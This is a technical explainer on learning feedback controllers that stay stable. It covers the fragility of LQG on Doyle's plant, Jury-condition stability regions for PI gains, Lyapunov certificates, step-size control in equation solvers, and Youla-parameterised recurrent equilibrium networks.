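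Even if every unstable controller has infinite cost, minimising the cost ensures stability only for the plant used to compute it. For Doyle's plant with q = σ = 1, the optimal controller's average cost is 401 when m is exactly 1. The same controller costs 589 when m is 1.05 and about 2,250 when m is 1.055, and just above that the cost is infinite. The optimisation uses only the cost at m = 1. Because that cost is correct, even unlimited data from a plant with m = 1 would not reveal the nearby instability.

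When the cost is averaged over several plants, it grows without bound as the controller approaches instability on any one of them. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* keeps the loop stable for all the sampled plants at every iteration, but not necessarily for plants outside the sample.

When the model is estimated from data, a low computed cost can even be a bad sign. In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues estimated a simple plant from noisy runs and designed the optimal controller for each estimate. The plant's two state variables reacted almost identically to its single action, so they were hard to control separately. With little data, many of the controllers were unstable on the true plant, and most of these had a computed cost lower than any controller could achieve on that plant. More data removed the discrepancy,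 but this plant needed far more data than a version that was easier to control.

### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's plant

Reinforcement learning could in principle avoid the problem, since it searches for a controller directly and does not need a filter built on a model. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a discrete-time version of Doyle's example with q = σ = 1,000. They searched over controllers with four parameters, using gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. They computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly, instead of estimating them from trials, to avoid sampling error.

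| Controller | Average cost | Stable range of m | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best found by the search | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The learned controller is slightly less fragile than the LQG controller because the search stopped 8.3% short of the optimum. A better search would have brought its margin closer to the LQG controller's 0.07%.

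To fix this, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the action during training by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b. Controllers that are unstable for some of these values score badly, so the search moves away from them. As b rose from 0 to 0.4, the margin widened and the average cost on the original plant increased. The same happened on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. But training with stronger random disturbances reduced the margin on Doyle's plant. Such disturbances act on the plant from outside, whereas an error in m changes how the plant responds to the controller.

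In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) later analysed training LQR controllers on randomly varied plants. If the plants are drawn from a suitable distribution, the excess over the optimal cost shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulate. When data are scarce, robust control does better because it can stabilise a plant that the designer knows only roughly, although it may be more cautious than necessary.

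### How much data a fragile problem needs

Lee and colleagues ask how close any learning algorithm can come to the optimal LQG controller. The algorithm receives N recorded runs of a plant with an unknown parameter and returns a fixed linear controller that stabilises it. They consider the hardest plant in a small neighbourhood of the given one. Once N is large enough, the expected excess over the optimal cost is, for a single parameter, at least

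H/(4·F·N).

F is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one run determines the parameter. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer computes the controller from a slightly wrong estimate of it.

Their first example is a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant, in which σ is both the weight on effort and the variance of the measurement noise. As σ shrinks, the optimal cost and F approach constants, but H grows like 2,048·σ^(−3/2). Cutting σ to a hundredth multiplies the number of runs needed for a given excess cost by a thousand. A more accurate sensor makes learning harder here because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive. Lee and colleagues found the same growth rate for a plant that is stable without control. When the controller can measure every state, H grows only like 9/√σ, and the same cut requires ten times as many runs.

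In another example, the fragile problem is also hard to measure. As a sensor parameter s grows, the optimal cost settles at about 28, while H grows in proportion to s and F falls like 1/s². Increasing s tenfold therefore requires a thousand times as many runs. Adding strong random actions during the recordings raised F more than 900-fold, but F still fell as s grew.

The choice of algorithm makes little difference to these figures. The simplest method estimates the parameter and designs the optimal controller as if the estimate were exact. Its excess cost approaches twice the lower bound as N grows. The bound limits average performance among controllers that stabilise the plant, so it does not measure how often a learned controller will be unstable.

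All of this assumes that the true plant is among the models the learner considers. Lee and colleagues also consider a designer who fixes one actuator coefficient at 1 + ε when its true value is 1. The learner's estimate of the remaining parameter converges to the correct value, but an excess cost proportional to ε²·H remains however much data it collects.

### What robustness costs

Doyle's result shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins in general, but a designer can still check the margins of a particular controller and change the design if they are too small. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the counterexample led to much research in the 1980s on restoring the margins that LQR has. In one such method, loop transfer recovery, the designer designs the filter as if an extra disturbance entered together with the control action.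 The filter then relies less on its prediction of what each action will do.

Doyle's plant with q = σ = 1 shows the size of this tradeoff. Let μ be the intensity of the fictitious noise. The true noise and the controller gain f stay the same.

| μ | Average cost when m = 1 | Stable range of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 401 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 8 | 498 | 0.868 to 1.142 |
| 99 | 1,011 | 0.774 to 1.347 |

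The upper margin becomes about two and a half times as large, while the average cost rises by 24%. The added robustness can also improve performance when the model is wrong. If m is really 1.05, the average cost is 502 for the design with μ = 8 and 589 for the nominally optimal one. But if the model is exact, the extra cost remains. Lee and colleagues make the same point about learned controllers, where fictitious noise prevents the performance that abundant data would otherwise allow.

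Lee and colleagues call their version of Doyle's plant contrived, but say that plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others are similarly sensitive. MacMillan and McCuller found this fragility in the system that keeps the mirrors aligned in LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. They computed LQG controllers for one alignment loop with many different weightings of two goals, keeping the mirrors steady and adding little noise to the detector's signal. All of them had phase margins below 10 degrees, while the usual minimum is 30. The observatory's operating conditions drift, so such a controller could become unstable in use.

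To fix this, they kept the average cost but also limited the peak of the loop's response over all frequencies, which control engineers call its H∞ norm. A lower peak means a larger phase margin. The resulting controllers resemble those that LIGO's engineers tune by hand.

The lecture post *At least it's an ethos?* is more sceptical. It calls LQR's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", since they vanish once measurements are noisy, and argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. Engineers need some of that expertise to judge how wrong the model might be, because they can't get this from the cost function. In the table above, μ = 8 is enough if m may be off by 10%, but an actuator 20% stronger than the model assumes would still destabilise the loop.

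## Finding the stable region for a few learned parameters

Suppose a designer knows that an actuator may be up to 20% stronger or weaker than the model assumes. If the controller has only one or two parameters, the designer can often use that range to calculate exactly which parameter values keep the loop stable. Training can then search only those values.

### Two gains and three inequalities

Let x be the deviation of the water level in a tank from its target. The level stays where it is until a pump changes it:

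x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t),

where b is how far one unit of pumping moves the level. If the tank has a steady leak, a proportional controller leaves a permanent offset, as the cruise control did on a hill. The controller therefore also uses the running sum s of past deviations:

u(t) = −(Kp·x(t) + Ki·s(t)), with s(t+1) = s(t) + x(t).

The two gains Kp and Ki are the parameters to learn. The state is now the pair (x, s), and each step multiplies it by the matrix with rows (1 − bKp, −bKi) and (1, 1). The eigenvalues are the roots of

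λ² − (2 − bKp)·λ + (1 − bKp + bKi) = 0.

For a quadratic λ² + c₁λ + c₀, both roots have an absolute value below 1 exactly when the three Jury conditions hold:

- 1 + c₁ + c₀ > 0,
- 1 − c₁ + c₀ > 0,
- c₀ < 1.

The first two conditions mean that the quadratic is positive at λ = 1 and at λ = −1. This rules out having exactly one root above 1 or exactly one below −1. The remaining unstable cases are two real roots above 1, two real roots below −1, and a complex pair of magnitude 1 or more. In each case the product of the roots, which equals c₀, is at least 1, so the third condition excludes it.

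For the tank, the conditions become

- bKi > 0,
- 4 − 2bKp + bKi > 0,
- bKi < bKp.

With b = 1, the stability conditions describe the inside of a triangle whose corners (Kp, Ki) are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 4). On the edge from (0, 0) to (4, 4), the level oscillates forever, slowly or quickly. On the edge from (2, 0) to (4, 4), one eigenvalue is −1, so the level can jump from one side of the target to the other at every step without settling. On the bottom edge, Ki is zero, so the sum has no effect. The level still returns to its target, but the sum does not return to zero, so the loop fails the stability test.

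The triangle depends on whether the controller's sum includes the current deviation. In this controller, the sum stops one step earlier. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) includes the current deviation, which is also common. (A PID controller adds a third term to the two used here, proportional to the deviation's rate of change.) Including the current deviation moves the third corner of the tank's triangle from (4, 4) to (0, 4), so the gains (3, 2.8), which are stable in this controller, become unstable.

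### A range of plants

Now suppose that b is fixed but unknown, somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The gains appear in the conditions only as bKp and bKi, so the triangle for any b is the original one with its coordinates divided by b. These triangles are nested, and the smallest, for b = 1.2, has corners (0, 0), (5/3, 0) and (10/3, 10/3). Gains inside it are stable for every fixed b in the range, but its area is about 31% smaller than the original triangle's.

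Suppose that training with b = 1 returns the gains (1.8, 0.1). At b = 1 the eigenvalues are 0.94 and −0.74, so the loop is stable. At b = 1.2 they are 0.94 and −1.10, so the deviation grows by about 10% and switches sign at each step. The loop stops being stable at b = 8/7, or about 1.14.

A single check at b = 1.2 covers the whole range here because the triangles are nested. In general, a loop that is stable at both ends of a range can be unstable in the middle.

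### Projection, reparameterisation and penalties

The most direct repair is projection, which replaces gains outside the region with the nearest gains inside it. The condition that fails at b = 1.2 is 2Kp − Ki < 10/3, since the gains (1.8, 0.1) give 3.5. The nearest point on that edge is (1.733, 0.133), but there an eigenvalue is exactly −1 and the loop is still not stable. The designer therefore moves every edge inward by a safety margin. A margin of 0.15 changes this condition to approximately 2Kp − Ki ≤ 3, and the nearest allowed gains are then

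(1.8, 0.1) − 0.1·(2, −1) = (1.6, 0.2).

With these gains the spectral radius lies between 0.86 and 0.87 for every b in the range. The loop stays stable until b reaches 4/3, which is 11% above the assumed maximum. In this case the repair also improves the loop at b = 1, where the spectral radius falls from 0.94 to 0.86.

Projecting once, after training, is enough for stability. But the nearest stable gains are not necessarily the best ones, so the usual practice is to project after every gradient step. When the stable region is a triangle, each projection takes only a few operations.

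Another approach is to choose parameters that cannot describe an unstable loop. The algorithm learns three unrestricted numbers θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + exp(θ₃)).

The gains are the weighted average of the corners:

(Kp, Ki) = w₁·(0, 0) + w₂·(5/3, 0) + w₃·(10/3, 10/3).

Since all the weights are positive, the gains are always strictly inside the triangle. The repaired gains (1.6, 0.2) correspond to weights of 0.10, 0.84 and 0.06. Ordinary gradient descent can change the θs freely, and every controller it produces, even early in training, is stable for every b from 0.8 to 1.2. The idea of building the constraint into the parameters also extends to neural networks.

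In exact arithmetic the weights never reach zero, but on a computer they can round to zero and put the gains on the edge. Changes in θ also affect the weights less and less near a corner, so training can become very slow. Taking the weighted average of the corners of the smaller triangle, which excludes the margin, avoids the rounding problem. Those corners are about (0.36, 0.15), (1.57, 0.15) and (2.79, 2.58).

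Mixing corners works because the region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With more parameters, the stable region is often not convex. For example, a loop with three state variables and three gains can have all its eigenvalues at 0.9 with one set of gains and at −0.9 with another. The gains halfway between give a spectral radius of 1.56, so that loop is unstable. For such a plant, the designer needs a convex region inside the stable one, which excludes some stable controllers.

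It is tempting to keep the original training procedure and add a penalty for leaving the region. A small calculation shows why this gives no guarantee. Suppose the loss near its minimum is the squared distance from (1.8, 0.1), and add ρ·v², where v is the amount by which 2Kp − Ki exceeds 10/3. At the minimum of the total,

v = (1/6) / (1 + 5ρ).

This is positive for every finite ρ, so at b = 1.2 the loop is unstable whatever the weight. With ρ = 10, the deviation grows by only 0.2% a step and takes about 340 steps to double. The penalty slows the growth enough that the instability could go unnoticed in a short trial.

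Starting the penalty earlier, at 2Kp − Ki = 3, produces stable gains in this example if ρ is above 0.1, but ρ would have to be above 10 if the loss were a hundred times as steep. A designer rarely knows the steepness in advance, and training may stop before it reaches the minimum. Checking the final gains against the Jury conditions establishes whether they are stable, so the guarantee comes from the check, and the penalty only makes the gains more likely to pass.

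A logarithmic barrier is a stronger kind of penalty. It adds −c·log(g) to the objective, where g is some measure of the distance to the edge of the stable region, so the objective rises without limit as g approaches zero. An optimiser that starts inside the region and rejects any step that lands outside will stay inside. If it doesn't reject those steps, one long gradient step can jump across the edge.

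### Gains that change during operation

The Jury conditions assume that the gains and b stay fixed. Switching between stable matrices can make a loop diverge, even when the matrices are much milder than in the earlier example. Let A have rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let B have rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both have a spectral radius of 0.5, but alternating between them multiplies the state by about 4.5 every two steps.

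The growth occurs because each matrix, even on its own, temporarily lengthens some states before they decay. A takes the state (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), and it can lengthen a state by a factor of at most 2.12 in one step. B has the same maximum, and reaches it in the direction in which A leaves the state it lengthens most. Alternating the two matrices therefore lengthens that state again before it can decay, by a total factor of 2.12², or about 4.5, over two steps.

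The same thing happens in the tank. The gain pairs (3, 2.8) and (0.2, 0.1) both lie in the smaller triangle, but if the controller alternates between them with b = 1, the deviation grows about 3.3-fold every two steps. A learning algorithm that adjusts the gains while the pump is running could therefore always keep them inside the triangle and still make the tank overflow.

To rule this out, the designer needs a shared Lyapunov function, a single V that falls at every step for every matrix the loop may use. A separate function for each matrix is not enough, because a function that falls under one matrix can rise under another. For example, x₁² + 16·x₂² falls at every step under A, but a single step of B takes the state from (1, 0) to (0.5, 2) and raises this function from 1 to 64.25. No function can fall under both A and B, because alternating them makes the state diverge.

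For the repaired gains (1.6, 0.2) a shared function does exist:

V = 3x² + 3xs + 2s².

One step with b = 1.2 lowers V by about 1.22x² + 1.16xs + 0.55s², and one step with b = 0.8 lowers it by about 1.60x² + 0.05xs + 0.40s². Both amounts are positive for every state other than zero. For any b in between, the next state lies on the line segment between the next states for b = 0.8 and b = 1.2. V is convex, so its value there is no higher than the larger of its values at the two ends. These two checks therefore prove that the loop stays stable even if b changes at every step between 0.8 and 1.2.

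The same argument applies to the gains, because the next state also depends linearly on them. The gains for which this V falls at every step form a convex region inside the triangle, and a controller can vary its gains freely within that region and remain stable. The region is smaller than the triangle, so a controller that adapts this way has fewer gains to choose from. Failing to find a shared quadratic function does not prove instability, since a more complicated function may exist.

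V also limits how far the level can stray from the target, which the spectral radius does not. If the level starts 1 unit from the target with s = 0, V starts at 3 and can only fall. The smallest V compatible with a given x is 1.875x², so the deviation never exceeds √(3/1.875), or about 1.27. At b = 1.2, the gains (3, 2.8) give a spectral radius of 0.872, close to the first controller's 0.866, but a deviation of 1 goes to −2.6, then 3.4, then −3.5 before it dies out. If the tank wall is 3 units above the target level, this second controller overflows the tank even though it is stable, while the first keeps the level below the wall.

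### Actuator limits and unmodelled behaviour

A real pump has a maximum rate. Suppose b = 1, the action is limited to between −1 and 1, and the level starts 10 units too high. With the gains (1.6, 0.2), the controller computes an action of −16, but the pump can only apply −1. The level falls by 1 unit a step and reaches its target after ten steps, but by then the running sum is 55. The sum keeps the pump at full power in the same direction, an effect control engineers call windup, and the level ends up 6 units too low before it turns back. From a start of 100 units too high, it overshoots by 94.

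The simplest fix is to stop adding to the sum while the pump is at its limit. The level then reaches the target after ten steps with no overshoot. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues use a variant called back-calculation, which corrects the integral term by a multiple of the difference between the action applied and the action the controller computed. With either method, the loop is no longer linear, so the Jury conditions apply only while the pump stays within its limits.

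If the plant is unstable without control, an actuator limit can make recovery impossible. The tilt of the balancing vehicle described earlier grows by 20% at each step without control. If the action can reduce the tilt by at most 1 per step, no controller can bring back a tilt above 5, because that tilt would grow by more than 1 in a step.

The guarantee can also fail because the plant differs from the model in a way that no value of b describes, though some such differences are harmless. If the level follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), the repaired gains keep the loop stable for any fixed a between 0.8 and 2.12, although the design assumed a = 1. But if each action takes effect one step late, the loop has a third state variable, and the same gains make the deviation grow by 27% a step at b = 1. A margin of 0.15 around the edges of the triangle does not prevent this, because the delay changes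 the shape of the whole region.

Nonlinearity can limit a stability guarantee to small deviations. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues train PID gains on a plant with an added term proportional to the square of the error. Their loss measures only one step, so it is quadratic in the gains, and gradient descent reaches its minimum from any starting point. With the resulting gains, the loop is stable near the target, where its spectral radius is 10/11, but diverges from large enough errors. They note that the convergence proof applies only to training. For the closed loop, they compute a separate Lyapunov function that is valid in a limited region.

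### Step-size control in equation solvers

Programs that solve differential equations contain a feedback loop of this kind, with parameters that developers tune on test problems. The program advances the solution in time steps. After each step, it estimates the error, often by comparing two formulas of different accuracy, and then chooses the next step size. If the estimated error is too large, the program rejects the step and repeats it with a smaller step size, which wastes the work done on the rejected step.

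A common rule multiplies the step size by powers of recent results:

Δt(n+1) = Δt(n) · ε(n+1)^(β₁/k) · ε(n)^(β₂/k) · ε(n−1)^(β₃/k),

where ε is the tolerance divided by the estimated error, and k is a fixed number that depends on the error estimate. In logarithms the products become sums, so the logarithm of the step size is a running sum of past errors. With β₁ alone, the rule is an integral or "I" controller, and with β₁ and β₂ it is a proportional-integral or "PI" controller.

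The loop can oscillate when the solver's stability limits the step size. If the step is too long, an explicit solver (one that computes each new value directly from known ones) gives a growing result even when the true solution decays. The estimated error then rises, and the controller shortens the step. With shorter steps the computed solution decays, the estimated error falls, and the controller lengthens the step again. The equilibrium is the longest step for which the solver does not amplify the solution, and the controller should settle there instead of oscillating around it.

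Ranocha and Giesselmann (2023), in *Stability of step size control based on a posteriori error estimates*, linearise the loop around this equilibrium and compute the spectral radius of the resulting matrix. When an I controller is used with Heun's method, a simple second-order solver, and the Euler method is the comparison formula, the matrix has rows (1, μ) and (−1/2, 0), where μ measures how strongly the solver's growth factor reacts to a relative change in step size. The characteristic polynomial is λ² − λ + μ/2, so the Jury conditions for stability require μ to lie between 0 and 2. For a solution that decays without oscillating, μ is exactly 2, the upper limit of this range. For an oscillation that decays at a rate equal to its frequency, μ is about 3.5 and the spectral radius is about 1.33.

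They then ran several combinations on a test problem that passes through this range. With a standard PI setting of β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = −0.2, the theory predicts a stable loop for a third-order solver by Bogacki and Shampine, but not for Heun's method with the Euler comparison. The counts agree:

| Solver | Controller | Accepted steps | Rejected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heun with Euler comparison | I | 1,877 | 263 |
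| Heun with Euler comparison | PI | 1,918 | 55 |
| Bogacki–Shampine, third order | I | 1,318 | 120 |
| Bogacki–Shampine, third order | PI | 1,330 | 1 |

When the error estimate was instead based on how far the computed solution is from satisfying the equation, the PI controller was stable for Heun's method as well and rejected no steps. The error estimate acts as the sensor in this loop, so changing it changes which parameters are stable.

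An unstable step-size loop did not ruin these computations, because rejecting bad steps keeps the swings bounded. The programs also limit how much the step size can change at once. The stability analysis leaves out this limiter, which makes no difference near the equilibrium because the limiter hardly alters small changes. The linear theory therefore predicts whether swings will start but not how large they become.

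In *Optimized Runge-Kutta Methods with Automatic Step Size Control*, Ranocha, Dalcin and colleagues (2021) restrict their search for the three βs to the stable region. For each solver, they took a grid of values, discarded the combinations that the spectral-radius test found unstable, and ran the rest on three fluid-flow problems at tolerances from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹. They chose the final values by comparing how much computation each combination needed, with some human judgement. The test guarantees only local stability of the step size, so they still needed the simulations to find which stable settings were efficient.

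Parameter values that are stable for one solver may not be stable for another. A PI setting with β₁ = 0.7 and β₂ = −0.4 works reasonably well with the Dormand–Prince solver it was designed for. On a simple wave problem with a different fifth-order solver, the same setting needed 5,015 evaluations of the equation and rejected 132 steps. The values that Ranocha and colleagues found for that solver, 0.28 and −0.23, needed 4,119 evaluations and rejected no steps, with almost the same final error. For another solver and its error estimate, they found no stable setting among the PID controllers they tried, so they left that solver out of their comparison.

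The linear theory does not apply to some solvers. Modified Patankar–Runge–Kutta methods keep quantities such as chemical concentrations positive at any step size by weighting their terms with ratios that depend on the solution, which makes the update nonlinear even when the equation is linear. In *Using Bayesian Optimization to Design Time Step Size Controllers*, Izgin and Ranocha (2023) therefore used Bayesian optimisation to tune five controller parameters without a known stable region. This method builds a statistical model of the objective from the runs so far and uses it to choose the next parameters to try. The objective combined the number of steps and the final error over four training problems and eight tolerances. Runs that exceeded a million accepted steps or 10,000 rejected ones received large penalties, and the search also penalised settings whose error did not shrink properly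 with more work.

For one second-order and two third-order methods, the search found parameters with a slightly lower objective value than the best standard settings, for example 4.257 against 4.299. These parameters also did well when Izgin and Ranocha tried them on further problems, including variants of a training problem and a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. The results support using them on similar problems, but there is no guarantee that the step size won't swing or collapse on some other equation. The solver does guarantee that the solution stays positive, whatever the controller does.

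### An adaptive controller that chose unstable gains

*Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Ito and Wasa, 2025) uses an optimiser to choose new PID gains every 0.2 seconds. A neural network, trained on data and the known equations of motion, predicts how the plant will respond. The optimiser uses the network's gradients to lower a loss that combines tracking error, control effort and the squared size of the gains. Ito and Wasa added the last term partly to keep the gains stable.

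In a simulation of a mass on a spring with a damper, the method tracked a changing target much better than a PID controller with fixed gains. Its error fell to between 0.001 and 0.01 metres, while the fixed controller kept oscillating with errors of around 0.1 metres. But when Ito and Wasa examined each set of gains as if it were permanent, they found that the gains chosen after 20 seconds did not guarantee stability. To confirm this, they froze the gains at their 25-second values and applied a constant disturbance, and the system diverged.

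The gain penalty may have contributed to the problem. For fixed gains, the loop is stable when the gains are positive and

(Kd + D)·(Kp + K) > M·Ki,

where Kd is the gain on the rate of change, M is the mass, K the spring constant and D the damping. This is a Routh–Hurwitz condition, the continuous-time counterpart of the Jury conditions. At 20 seconds the target moved to a position where the controller had to push against the spring constantly, which requires Ki. Once the error is close to zero, Kp and Kd no longer reduce the tracking error, so the penalty favours shrinking them. Ito and Wasa derive this effect for a robot arm holding a fixed position. In the mass-spring system, with M = K = 1 and D = 0.5, the loop would tolerate a Ki of only 0.5 if both other gains shrank to zero. Large values of Kp and Kd, which the penalty discourages, would leave more room.

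They then added a logarithmic barrier based on the Routh–Hurwitz condition and increased its weight during each optimisation. All the gains now satisfied the condition, and the loop passed the same freezing test. Tracking also improved, partly because the optimiser kept Kp and Kd larger. The original optimiser had therefore missed better gains inside the stable region, perhaps because it optimised each 0.2-second interval separately.

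The barrier ensures that each set of gains would be stable if held fixed, but the controller keeps changing the gains. Ito and Wasa acknowledge that testing each set separately proves nothing about the stability of the time-varying loop. A loop that alternates between the matrices A and B would pass the test and still diverge. A loop can also fail the test and converge, for example by alternating between a matrix that doubles the first state variable and divides the second by ten and one that divides the first by ten and doubles the second. A similar effect may have kept the original controller on target while its gains were individually unstable. A stability proof for the adaptive loop would need a shared Lyapunov function or a limit on how fast the gains may change.

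The stability condition also uses the known equations of the mass and spring. The neural network's model differs slightly from these equations, and a barrier alone doesn't show how much difference the loop can tolerate. Ito and Wasa also simulate a two-joint robot arm, but without a stability constraint, because explicit conditions like this one are usually too hard to derive for nonlinear plants like the arm.

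## Training neural controllers that are stable by construction

The stable gains for the tank form a triangle, and simple arithmetic keeps training inside it. A neural controller can have hundreds of thousands of weights, and no one can map its stable region this way. Training can still guarantee stability by staying among controllers that are provably stable, even if these are only part of the region. One method adds a network to a controller that already works, in a way that cannot destabilise the loop. Another moves the weights after each update to a point where a matrix inequality proves stability. A third allows only networks with a certain structure, for which the physics of the plant ensures stability.

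### The Youla parameterisation

Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera independently developed the first method for linear plants in the 1970s. It starts from a model of the plant and one controller that stabilises it. Take the balancing vehicle whose tilt grows by 20% a step, and add a disturbance w and sensor noise v:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),
y(t) = x(t) + v(t).

The controller contains an observer, which runs a copy of the model and corrects it with each measurement, as the Kalman filter does in LQG control:

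x̂(t+1) = 1.2·x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.9·s(t), with s(t) = y(t) − x̂(t).

The number s is the gap between the measured and the predicted output. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, call these gaps "surprises". The base controller u = −0.8·x̂ already stabilises the vehicle, and the Youla form adds a term that depends only on the surprises:

u(t) = −0.8·x̂(t) + Q(s).

Q can be any stable system, including a nonlinear one with a memory of earlier surprises.

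Let e = x − x̂ be the observer's error. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

e(t+1) = 0.3·e(t) + w(t) − 0.9·v(t).

The action cancels because the plant and the model both receive it, so the output of Q has no effect on later surprises. The tilt follows

x(t+1) = 0.4·x(t) + 0.8·e(t) + Q(s) + w(t).

Disturbances drive the error, the error drives Q, and Q drives the tilt. Because each stage is stable and the tilt does not feed back into the error, the whole chain is stable.

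Feeding Q the raw measurement instead would create such a path. With u = −0.8·x̂ + 0.7·y, the tilt grows by 10% a step, even though multiplying by 0.7 is harmless by itself. Adding a network to a working controller in this way is called residual reinforcement learning. It is common, but it does not preserve stability in general.

In the Youla form, even Q(s) = 70·s leaves the loop stable, but it is a terrible controller. A single disturbance of size 1 pushes the tilt to 71 one step after it appears. Q can also move the resting point. If it outputs 0.6 when there is no surprise, the vehicle settles at a tilt of 1 instead of 0. The theorems therefore use a slightly different notion of stability, called contraction, in which two runs with the same inputs but different starting states approach each other exponentially. For the vehicle to return to the target, Q must also output zero when there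 are no surprises.

For linear plants the Youla form leaves out no stabilising controller. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, prove this for controllers that make the loop contracting and limit how strongly it responds to a change in the disturbances. Their argument constructs the required Q. Given some controller, let Q run the observer, add its prediction to the surprise to recover the measurement, compute the given controller's action, and output the difference from the base action. For the vehicle and the controller u = −y, this gives

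x̂(t+1) = 0.2·x̂(t) − 0.1·s(t), Q(s) = −0.2·x̂(t) − s(t).

The controller u = −y multiplies the vehicle's tilt by the same factor, 0.2. For u = −0.1·y, which is too weak to balance the vehicle, both factors are 1.1. Q is therefore stable exactly when the given controller stabilises the plant.

The guarantee covers disturbances to the state as well as the sensor, so it rules out the hidden cancellation in Sznaier and Bozdag's tracking example. A controller under which a small disturbance to the action grows without bound has no stable Q.

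### A network that is stable for every choice of weights

Q needs memory to be useful, so the natural choice is a recurrent neural network, which passes part of its internal state to the next step. But an ordinary recurrent network can be unstable on its own. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) introduces a design, the REN, that avoids this. With constant terms left out, its equations are

q(t+1) = A·q(t) + B₁·n(t) + B₂·s(t),
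n(t) = σ(C₁·q(t) + D₁₁·n(t) + D₁₂·s(t)),
output = C₂·q(t) + D₂₁·n(t) + D₂₂·s(t).

Here q is the memory, n lists the outputs of the neurons, and σ is a function such as tanh whose slope lies between 0 and 1. Since n appears on both sides of the second equation, the computer must solve for n at every step. This amounts to running an infinitely deep network with the same weights in each layer. If D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the computer can find n in a single pass.

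*Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) shows that a REN is contracting if a certain symmetric matrix built from its weights is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. Checking this after each update would be slow, so training instead adjusts a matrix X, from which the program computes the weights. It computes weights that make the symmetric matrix equal to XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity matrix, which is positive definite for any X.

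With one memory variable and no neurons, the idea fits in a line. The REN reduces to q(t+1) = a·q(t) + input, which is stable when |a| is below 1. Let the algorithm learn two unrestricted numbers p and r, and set

a = 2pr / (p² + r² + ε),

with a small positive ε. Because p² + r² is never less than 2|pr|, a always lies between −1 and 1. With p = 3 and r = 2 it is about 0.92, and even p = 300 and r = −299 gives a stable value. This is the same kind of reparameterisation as the softmax weights for the tank.

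Wang and colleagues also prove that a large enough REN can approximate any contracting Q with a limited response as closely as desired, if the surprises stay within a fixed bound. A REN of a given size covers fewer of these Qs. In *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) point out that RENs restrict the search to behaviour that particular Lyapunov functions can certify.

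Every choice of weights gives a stable loop, so training can stop at any moment and leave a stabilising controller. Galimberti and colleagues call this fail-safe design and consider it especially important for neural networks, whose training may never reach the best solution. A controller whose training stops early may still perform worse than the base controller.

The loss does not have to encourage stability either. In *Youla-REN*, Wang and Manchester (2021) trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, using a loss that counted only control effort. Doing nothing minimizes this loss but lets the pole fall. Their Youla controller, with a REN as Q, still learned to balance the pole with little effort, although the system could drift slowly to a resting point away from the target.

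### Long tests of Doyle's plant

Barbara and colleagues tested the method on Doyle's LQG example with high weights, where the optimal controller is very close to instability. The base controller was an LQG controller designed for weaker disturbances than the actual ones. They compared a Youla-REN with a residual version in which the same kind of network received the raw measurements, and trained both on 100-second runs with ten random seeds.

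The Youla-REN converged smoothly to nearly the optimal average cost. The residual networks remained far from it, and their cost fluctuated because training repeatedly encountered unstable controllers. Two of the residual controllers, saved at different stages of training, had a lower cost than the base controller over the training horizon but diverged in longer runs. This is the short-trial problem again, and the Youla-REN avoids it because its stability does not depend on the length of the runs.

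However, the experiment assumes an exact model. The formula for Doyle's plant shows that, with these weights, the optimal controller fails to stabilise the plant if the actuator is 0.1% stronger than modelled. A learned controller that comes close to the optimum is likely to be fragile too. The Youla form doesn't rule this out, because it includes every stabilising controller, even those that barely stabilise the plant.

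### When the plant differs from the model

The proof for the vehicle relied on the action cancelling in the error equation. If the vehicle responds to m·u while the observer assumes u, (m − 1)·u remains in the equation. The output of Q then affects later surprises, so Q is part of a feedback loop after all.

For Q(s) = c·s, the Jury conditions give the stable values of c. With an exact model, any c is stable. If the actuator is 1% stronger than the model assumes, c must lie between about −83 and 73. If it is 10% stronger, c must lie between about −8.6 and 6.7. The controller with c = 70 becomes unstable when the actuator is 1.04% too strong.

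A neural Q is harder to analyse because it is nonlinear and has memory, but the small-gain theorem gives a stability condition that depends only on how much Q can amplify its input. Measure the size of a signal by the square root of its summed squares. If γ is the largest factor by which Q can amplify its input, and α is the largest factor by which the rest of the loop can amplify a signal from the output of Q back to the surprises, the loop is stable when Q is stable and α·γ is below 1, because every signal then shrinks on each trip around the loop. For the vehicle with m = 1.1, α is about 0.158, so the loop is stable for any stable Q with a gain γ below 6.3. This limit is slightly stricter than the exact limit of 6.7 for a constant c, but it applies to every such network. RENs can be built to satisfy a chosen gain limit.

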